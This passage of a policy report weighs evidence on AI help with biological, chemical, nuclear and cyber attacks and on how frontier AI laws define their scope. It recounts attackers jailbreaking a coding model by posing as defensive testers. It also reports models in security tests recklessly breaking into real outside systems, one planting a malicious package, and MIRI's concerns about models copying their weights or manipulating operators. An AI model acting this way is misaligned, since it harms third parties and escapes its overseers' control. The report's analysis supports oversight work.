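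That measure was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). On the easiest core task, growing cells, 69% of the model group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells than lighter users. Both the model group and the internet group named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

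The trial left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. The models are also old now. Most participants' work relied on systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was available only for roughly the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days.

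### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Nine successes among 153 people are very few from which to judge an effect. In the internet group five people succeeded and 71 did not, so the odds of success were 5 to 71. Suppose that the models had truly doubled those odds:

10 ÷ (10 + 71) ≈ 12.3%

If the models had doubled the odds of success, about nine or ten of the 77 people with models would have succeeded on average. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial would have missed an effect of this size about 64% of the time. If the models had tripled the odds, about 13 people would have succeeded on average, and the trial would have missed the effect about 27% of the time.

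With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 to reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level, a success rate more than two and a half times as high. The researchers' 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would be with the internet alone.

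The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a difference that about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect. The trial is therefore decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, but poor evidence that the models made no difference.

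### The dispute over hands-on skill

Sceptics often explain results like these by pointing to tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. A model can describe how to keep cells free of contamination, but it can't give a beginner the manual skill to do it.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, they estimate that an unsupervised beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. They point to the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an international biological engineering competition each year.

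Those students have teachers, working laboratories and nothing to hide, so they are better placed than a terrorist is likely to be. The trial only partly supports Jia and colleagues. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which was better than the researchers had expected, but very few people in either group completed all the core tasks.

The rest may have failed because of poor manual skill or bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at a step in the DNA task that required no manual skill, choosing the right pieces from a set. The original analysis credited 56 people in the model group with getting this right, of whom 12 (21%) finished the task. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29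 had used both the right pieces and the right method, and the 12 who finished are 41% of that number.

That makes manual skill look like a smaller obstacle than it first seemed, though 17 of the 29 still failed. The 29 may also have been more capable than the others, in which case better advice would not have raised the whole group's success rate to 41%. More worryingly, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. Repeating the trial with current models might therefore show more uplift, but no such repeat seems to have been published.

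People with basic university training in biology may be more important to test than beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they could gain more from AI, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. There seems to be no published wet-lab trial of such people, which is a serious gap given how many there are.

### What limited Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded cult, released biological agents several times from 1990 onwards and is not known to have killed anyone with them. It did kill people with sarin, both in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in its attack on the Tokyo subway. Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for the Center for a New American Security's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), concluded that chemical weapons are probably easier than biological ones for such a group.

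The cult's leading biologist had graduate training but no experience of making weapons, and money did not make up for that. A model could probably have eased this limit more than the cult's other limits. It could have answered questions in fields the cult's scientists did not know, and perhaps helped them realise that what they had made did not work, but it could not have given them practice. They were trained enough to use the advice, so the novice trial probably understates how much a model would have helped them.

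Materials were another obstacle. Scientists later established that the anthrax bacteria the cult sprayed over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993 were a harmless vaccine strain. An AI model cannot supply a dangerous strain, but it might help someone order DNA in a way that gets past a supplier's checks, and developers test for this. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria of one such test for one pathogen out of ten, although Anthropic doubts that the test shows whether the model's designs would work in practice.

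Secrecy made both problems worse. The cult could not openly hire specialists or ask colleagues why an experiment had failed. In early 1995, after a newspaper reported traces of sarin near its compound, it destroyed much of its stock, and it later made the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry. With an AI model, the cult could have got advice without telling another person about the plot. The developer might have noticed the questions if the model ran on its servers, but nobody would have if the cult ran an open-weight model on its own computers. The cult would still have had to hide its factory and the purchases needed to supply it, which no model could have done for it.

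Aum killed people with a chemical weapon, but the published evidence on AI and chemical weapons is unfortunately very thin. In May 2025 Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied partly on analysis by British and American government institutes. It had two experts test Mythos Preview in April 2026. Two of the three experts who tested Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while the third found it no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search. Three testers are too few to support a conclusion when they disagree that much.

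### Nuclear and radiological weapons

For decades, fissile material has been harder to get than the knowledge needed to design a nuclear weapon. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They had a credible design within three years. If an AI model helped a terrorist group do the same work in three weeks, the group would still need the fissile material to build a bomb.

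A state that is building its own nuclear industry could gain more, because producing the material is a long engineering project in which a model might save time or replace scarce specialists. There are no public measurements of this benefit. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, has worked with Anthropic since February 2024 to test the company's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic does not publish the results, and the agency gives the company only general measures and guidance, to protect secret information. The secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking the conclusions.

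Radioactive material is easier to find than nuclear bomb fuel because hospitals and industry use it. A radiological weapon is also technically much simpler than a nuclear one, so an AI model can probably add less. No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps with radiological weapons.

### How far to trust the measurements

Sceptics of the biological evidence argue that comparing a new model with internet search alone exaggerates what its release would add, because a real attacker already has AI, including open-weight models with the safeguards removed. They are right when an official is deciding about a single release. But if officials compare each model only with the one before it, many small increases could add up to a large danger without any one of them causing alarm. Anthropic raises a similar worry about its own testing, calling it a "frog-boiling effect". A fixed baseline,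 such as internet search alone, is better for deciding whether the country needs stronger defences overall.

Critics also complain that most tests measure knowledge rather than practical ability. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether the tests behind the 2025 safeguards show that amateurs could make a weapon. The wet-lab trial has since given sceptics good reason to doubt it. The developers' best reply is that the tests were useful mainly for ruling danger out, since a model that failed basic virology questions could not have helped an attacker much. Current models pass, which removes an easy reason to think them safe but doesn't prove that they are dangerous.

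Developers also have a stake in how dangerous their models are judged to be. They might exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, or play it down so that they can release them. Their published conclusions often depend on a handful of experts they chose, and they can redefine their own thresholds. In April 2026 Anthropic set its higher threshold at significant help to capable groups making new kinds of weapon. It said then that a literal reading would already cover many models, and that it would probably change the wording. By September a model crossed the threshold only if it could substitute for the rare experts such a project needs. The change is defensible, since almost any useful tool gives an expert some help, but an independent body would be better placed to make it.

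Safeguards can make a developer's product worse, which counts against the suspicion that developers exaggerate the risk. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that made the system switch to a weaker model about 85% less often in response to biology questions. Before the update, many ordinary users had evidently been getting a worse product. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also helped fund the wet-lab trial, and the researchers still published a main result that gave little support to the alarm.

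Even a reliable uplift figure would not measure the probability of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. The likelihood presumably rises less than the uplift because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. These forecasts are opinions, but they allow a rough comparison with the earlier break-even example. If the chance of an attack that killed 100,000 people were 1 in 1,000 a year, doubling it would add 0.1 percentage points. Oversight that removed the whole increase would be worth paying $200 million a year for, and would still be just about worthwhile if delays cost another $1 billion. It would not be worth a $10 billion delay unless the chance of an attack were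 already several times higher.

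## Judging the cyber threat and the record of misuse

Researchers can test a model's hacking skill much more directly than its usefulness to someone making a pathogen. They can build a simulated company network and see whether the model breaks in. If the model reports a flaw in a web browser, they can check whether the flaw is real. They can also compare test results with the public record of misuse, though that record is incomplete.

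Governments in 2026 reacted most strongly to the cyber threat. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Officials probably reacted so strongly because they had concrete evidence in the thousands of real flaws that software makers suddenly had to repair.

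### What Mythos could do

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker can take advantage of, and an exploit is code that does so. Few people have the skill to find serious vulnerabilities in well-tested software. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

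The model also wrote exploits far more often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave both models the same Firefox flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000, which a criminal gang could afford.

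Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning. If they are right, a developer cannot avoid the danger by not teaching its model to hack, and any rival whose model codes equally well will probably face the same danger.

Outsiders at first had to take much of this on trust, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired in April and Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. By the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and six security firms had checked 1,752 flaws that the model had reported in open-source software and rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating, so the model was good at finding flaws but noticeably worse at judging their severity. Mozilla's experience is better evidence, because Mozilla had to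 do the repairs. It fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

### Who could use it

Anthropic restricted the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

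In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. The new members are in more than 15 countries, and many work in power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools.

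By the autumn, restricted access had become more common. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In October Anthropic replaced its partner list with three levels of access that security professionals could apply for. In each case a private company decided which defenders got access first. Anthropic itself has suggested that an independent body might be better suited to run the work in the long term.

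### What outside testers measured

The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April on short puzzles, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and on simulated networks, in which it must link many steps together. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of the expert puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to take over a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

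The network was an easy target in some respects. The model started with access to it, no security staff were watching, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

The AI Security Institute's December test partly filled that gap. It used a new simulated network, Zero Energy, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

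| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, there was again no security team, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. A member of the public using the released model would not get the same result, though someone who stole the weights might. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that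 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

Estimates of the pace of improvement are less certain. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warns that only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, so the test is nearly too easy for the newest models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used a similar method before Mythos and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

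Gradual progress in an underlying skill such as programming can abruptly change what an attacker can do. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the latest gains as in line with long-term trends and cites a successful forecast of scores on a software engineering test. That is fair for programming in general, but it fits the Firefox results poorly, where the number of working exploits rose from two to 181 between one model and the next.

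Open-weight models are following closed ones quite closely. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. At that pace, an open-weight model would have been due to match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But the institute cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

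### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. A programmer can often repair an ordinary software flaw in days, but if the mathematics is weak, everyone who uses the method has to replace it, which can take years.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, withheld their methods, and said that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers and rests on different mathematics.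 Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

In July, by contrast, Anthropic had been open about a similar discovery. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk. The December findings concerned cryptography that people rely on now, and publishing the methods could have helped a hostile intelligence service.

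The secrecy also had drawbacks. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in a notice of its own, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may be compatible, since a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, but the public could not tell whether they were. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

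The episode is mildly encouraging about the developers' conduct, but it also shows how much depended on it. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but outsiders cannot check because the companies are keeping secret exactly when they discovered them. The danger arose before either company had released the models, when a review tied to release might not yet have begun.

### What states have done with AI

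All of this concerns what models can do. Evidence of how attackers have used them comes mostly from the developers, who can read suspicious conversations on their own services.

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI said they had closed accounts used by five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used the models for fairly ordinary work, such as translation, research and fixing code. Google reported in January 2025 that state-backed groups were using its Gemini model to work faster but had not gained new abilities, and OpenAI reached much the same conclusion about its own models that October.

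In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more serious case, in which attackers had used its Claude Code tool to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers broke into a small number of the organisations. They had misled the model by posing as a security firm carrying out defensive tests.

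Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. If people's share of the work fell to 10–20%, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The practical gain was probably smaller, because the attackers had to check the model's results. Anthropic said the model sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

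Outside security researchers doubted parts of the account. Some complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other defenders look for the same group. Others noted that the attackers relied largely on common hacking tools and mostly failed. These criticisms weaken the claim that AI made the group much more dangerous, but they are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a model carried out much of a real espionage operation. That narrower claim is consistent with the AI Security Institute's later test results.

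The same month, Google described malware that Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine and that queried a language model for commands while running. The model was one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen series, reached through another company's service, so the leading American developers would not have seen the requests. In February 2026, Google reported that state groups had still made no breakthrough with AI, although they were using it at more stages of an attack.

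A developer's report is good evidence of what someone typed into its model, but much weaker evidence of who that person was. Investigators infer a group's identity from clues such as shared servers, working hours and choice of targets, and a careful attacker can fake some of these. The developer also chooses which cases to publish, and it usually cannot see what happened inside the victim's network or what the attacker did with other models.

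Government agencies hear from victims and can examine the damage, but an exploit looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The NCSC expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by 2028. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. This judgement matches the developers' reports fairly well.

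A state's use of AI does not show that it needed AI, since state hacking groups already employed competent hackers. Evidence of uplift would be stronger if a group succeeded at something it could not do before. In August 2025 Anthropic reported a criminal case that comes closer to this, in which one hacker used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. That work would normally have taken a team.

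### Terrorists and lone attackers

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army special forces soldier, shot himself and blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven other people suffered minor injuries. Police said that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI said that the model had given only information already available on the internet, along with warnings.

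In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. According to the FBI, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors charged another man with supplying him large quantities of a chemical used in the bomb.

Police evidence of this kind shows quite reliably what an attacker asked a chatbot, because investigators can search his devices and obtain his account records. It shows little about what he would have done without the chatbot. Livelsberger had military training, and Bartkus allegedly had an accomplice and the materials. People built similar bombs long before chatbots existed. Neither attack came near the 50 deaths or serious injuries that the July FRONTIER Act uses to define a catastrophe, and neither involved a CBRN weapon or a cyberattack.

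Terrorist organisations have used AI more visibly for persuasion. Europol, the European Union's police agency, said in its 2025 terrorism report that extremists were using generative AI to make and spread propaganda. United Nations monitors have described similar experiments by Islamic State and its affiliates. Both bodies rely heavily on information from national governments. Propaganda is also much easier to see than private planning, especially if the planners use an open-weight model.

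The 2025 cases therefore give little reason either to pass new laws on mass-casualty attacks or to feel reassured about the risk. Attacks on that scale are so rare that a few years without one would be likely even if the danger had risen considerably. The cases also predate Mythos and the models that followed it.

### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

Defenders and attackers can use the same model to search the same software for flaws. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, and compare AI with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers became a standard way to make software safer, though people once feared they would mainly help attackers. A developer can run the model on a product before releasing it, so that many flaws never reach the public.

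The NCSC's November report adds that defenders own the systems they protect, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The evidence so far gives this view some support. Martin reported that developers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, yet experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks.

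Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the same agency, gave the opposing case in September. He argued that attacks suit automation well because an attacker's program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, while a defender's program often gets none. A defender's program can also shut down the business it is meant to protect if it makes a mistake, so a person has to approve its actions. Defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can", he wrote, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The agency's two positions are compatible, because Chismon was describing the present and the November report said defenders would have to invest to realise their advantage.

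The main bottleneck is repairing the flaws. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, and they had patched 75, or 14%. Many of the reports were recent and more repairs were on the way, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. A patch can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. In one experiment by Anthropic, Mythos Preview worked from 18 recent Firefox patches and built 8 working exploits without human help. In 2020 the security firm Mandiant studied 25 vulnerabilities of this kind and found that 16 took attackers a month or more to exploit. Organisations that are slow to install updates therefore have less time than they used to before attackers can exploit the flaws.

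Money also matters, because the AI Security Institute found that models kept making progress as it let them use more computing power. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) relays the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion that a defender must spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. This seems too pessimistic for widely used software, where one repair protects every customer who installs it and the costs can be shared. It is more convincing for a hospital or town council with its own unusual systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use to its partners and other participants, but most small organisations were not among them.

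In August a group of companies predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become more frequent and more complicated in the coming months, but also pointed to new ways for defenders to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The lack of a visible surge by November is weak evidence against the more alarming forecasts, because spies try to stay hidden and victims may take months to notice them.

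AI probably favours large software makers that can repair their products quickly, but favours attackers against organisations that cannot. A restricted release mostly helps the software makers and does little for a hospital that does not install the resulting updates. The NCSC says even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws for which a patch already exists. Britain is putting £70 million into a centre that will use AI to look for such weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and its government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products.

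## Deciding which dangers, models and developers to cover

A law on frontier AI has to define which dangers, models and companies it covers. The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (AGORA, 2024), which four senators published in April 2024, covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Officials deciding whether to license a model would have considered only its safeguards against those four. That December, the U.S. Senate bill S. 5616 added radiological weapons to the list but barred the office it would have created from requiring tests for any other risk.

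### Misuse alone or loss of control as well

A month after the framework's release, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of very capable AI, sent Senator Romney's office a letter titled *Re: Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). It called the proposal an excellent first step but objected that it left out loss of control. A model might launch a cyberattack to get more resources, copy its own weights to a less secure place or manipulate the people operating it. None of this requires a malicious user, and it can happen during training or internal use. MIRI therefore wanted tests during development as well as before release, and security measures to prevent models from escaping as well as from being stolen.

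MIRI admitted that such tests would be hard to design. To test for misuse, experts pick out the most dangerous actions, and testers see whether the model can carry them out, alone or with a non-expert. A test for loss of control has to establish everything a model can do, including things nobody thought to ask for.

That difficulty is one reason to prefer a narrow mandate. An official who blocks a model because it gave usable help with a pathogen can point to the result, which the developer can dispute, but there is much less to show when the concern is that a model might one day disobey. Another reason is fear of overreach. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, a response to California's working group on frontier AI, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) note that legislators worry about agencies stretching a law on extreme risks to cover ordinary chatbots. They propose a clause stating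 the law's purpose and the limits of any later update. The flat prohibition in S. 5616 served the same purpose more bluntly. The bill also left Congress a route to widen the law, since it required the office to study unforeseen risks and report on them at least every two years.

In a critique of one proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there is no agreed method for evaluating loss of control, or for evaluating cyber and CBRN capability. If so, poor measurement is a reason for caution about all these dangers, and does little to justify leaving out only loss of control.

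Events in 2026 then made loss of control much harder to ignore. In July an OpenAI model carried out a hack on its own. Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. In one case Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models dismissed signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026)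 and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies* (2026).

In the Anthropic cases, people had asked the models to attack something and a human error connected the models to real targets, so the cases are not evidence of models plotting to escape. But outsiders suffered real break-ins with no hostile user involved, and a law that covered only misuse would hardly have applied.

S. 5616 probably would not have prevented them, even though it covered cyber risks. Its review began when a developer wanted to release a model outside its own custody, and its definition covered only models "accessible to users in the United States". A model still being tested inside the company arguably fell outside both. Adding loss of control to the list of dangers would have achieved little unless the duties also began earlier.

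Legislators responded quickly. On 23 July two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill would also let the government order a shutdown or restrictions. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) gave developers' loss of control over AI agents as a reason to legislate, three months before he announced the MONITOR Act.

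The breakouts sped up a change that had already begun. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that covered both loss of control and weaponisation by foreign adversaries. U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House discussion draft dated 2 June, weeks before the OpenAI hack, counted a model "evading control" as a catastrophic risk.

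That June draft was weaker on misuse. Its definition covered a model's help with CBRN weapons, but it covered a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. This would have excluded a criminal directing a model step by step through a bank's network. The gap was odd because one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, wrote that Mythos's hacking ability had moved her to support the bill, according to a LawAI commentary. The July FRONTIER Act closed the gap by adding cyber weapons to the list. It also required companies to report cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls.

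Later proposals nearly all cover both misuse and loss of control. Anthropic's draft law would let the government block a model over biological weapons, cyberattacks or escape from its developer's control, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes official hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, modelled on the categories American agencies use for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

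It is now better for a law to cover both misuse by hostile users and harm that a model does on its own. A law limited to misuse would have been easier to administer in 2024, but the breakouts showed that a model can do the same kind of harm without a hostile user. Overreach is still a reasonable concern, but a high threshold for harm, such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, addresses it better than a short list of weapons does.

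### The compute threshold and how it ages

Most American proposals use the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations, including Executive Order 14110, the senators' framework, S. 5616, the 2025 bill and both 2026 House texts. Weil and colleagues defend compute as a first filter because it tracks advanced capabilities fairly well and is hard to evade. They concede that any exact figure is arbitrary, like a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, but most companies can easily tell whether they exceed the threshold.

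The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. MIRI told the senators that the compute needed for a given capability halved about every eight months. From April 2024 to December 2026 is 32 months, or four halvings:

10^26 ÷ 2^4 ≈ 6 × 10^24

At that pace, a capability that took 10^26 operations to reach when the senators published their framework now takes about a sixteenth as many. A company could train a model as capable as one the framework would have covered and stay far below its compute threshold.

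The pace is uncertain. MIRI took its figure from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which gave a plausible range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The same capability would now take about 2 × 10^25 operations with a 14-month halving time, or about 10^24 with a five-month one. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every three months. That figure describes the cost of running a model and also reflects cheaper chips, so it does not measure training efficiency directly, but it gives no reason to think that progress has slowed.

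Whether the threshold should fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover any model that could help someone make a pathogen has to fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to cover only the few most advanced models should rise as companies build bigger ones. MIRI clearly had the first purpose in mind and wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold quickly. The July FRONTIER Act is inconsistent on this point. The bill text listed on LegiScan requires officials to set the threshold so that it covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking advances in efficiency into account, but allows them only to raise it. If a dangerous model appeared at 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

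Allowing only increases protects small companies from a regulator trying to expand its authority. Weil and colleagues suggest less rigid protections, such as fixed review dates, public comment and a clause limiting updates to the most advanced models or to those that materially raise a named risk. These seem better, because a law that officials cannot extend will gradually stop covering the abilities that worried Congress.

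Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, makes the problem worse because the new model gains much of the older one's ability with less computing. Suppose a company spends 3 × 10^26 operations on a large model and then 10^25 on a smaller one that learns from it. Only the large model would exceed the threshold, even if the two perform almost equally well. The FRONTIER Act counts any computing that a developer spends on substantially modifying an earlier model, but does not mention the computing used to train a separate model to learn from. Weil and colleagues would let a developer file one set of documents for several similar models, but would extend rules against particular dangers to distilled models too.

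A user can also get more from a model by using more computing power when it runs, as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests showed. The model can then work on a problem for longer, or try many solutions and check them, so a model below the threshold may do what once took a larger one. Weil and colleagues reply that when two models use the same amount of computing power at run time, the one with more training still tends to do better, so training compute remains informative. This gap in the threshold matters more when the attacker is a state, which can pay for long runs much more easily than a lone attacker can.

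Specialised biology models are a separate gap in coverage. ESM3, a protein-design model released in 2024, took only about 10^24 operations to train. Biden's order would have covered it under its lower threshold for models trained on biological data. S. 5616 mentioned models designed for biology but covered them only above 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act excludes them because it covers only models with broad training data and general-purpose output.

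### Revenue and spending lines

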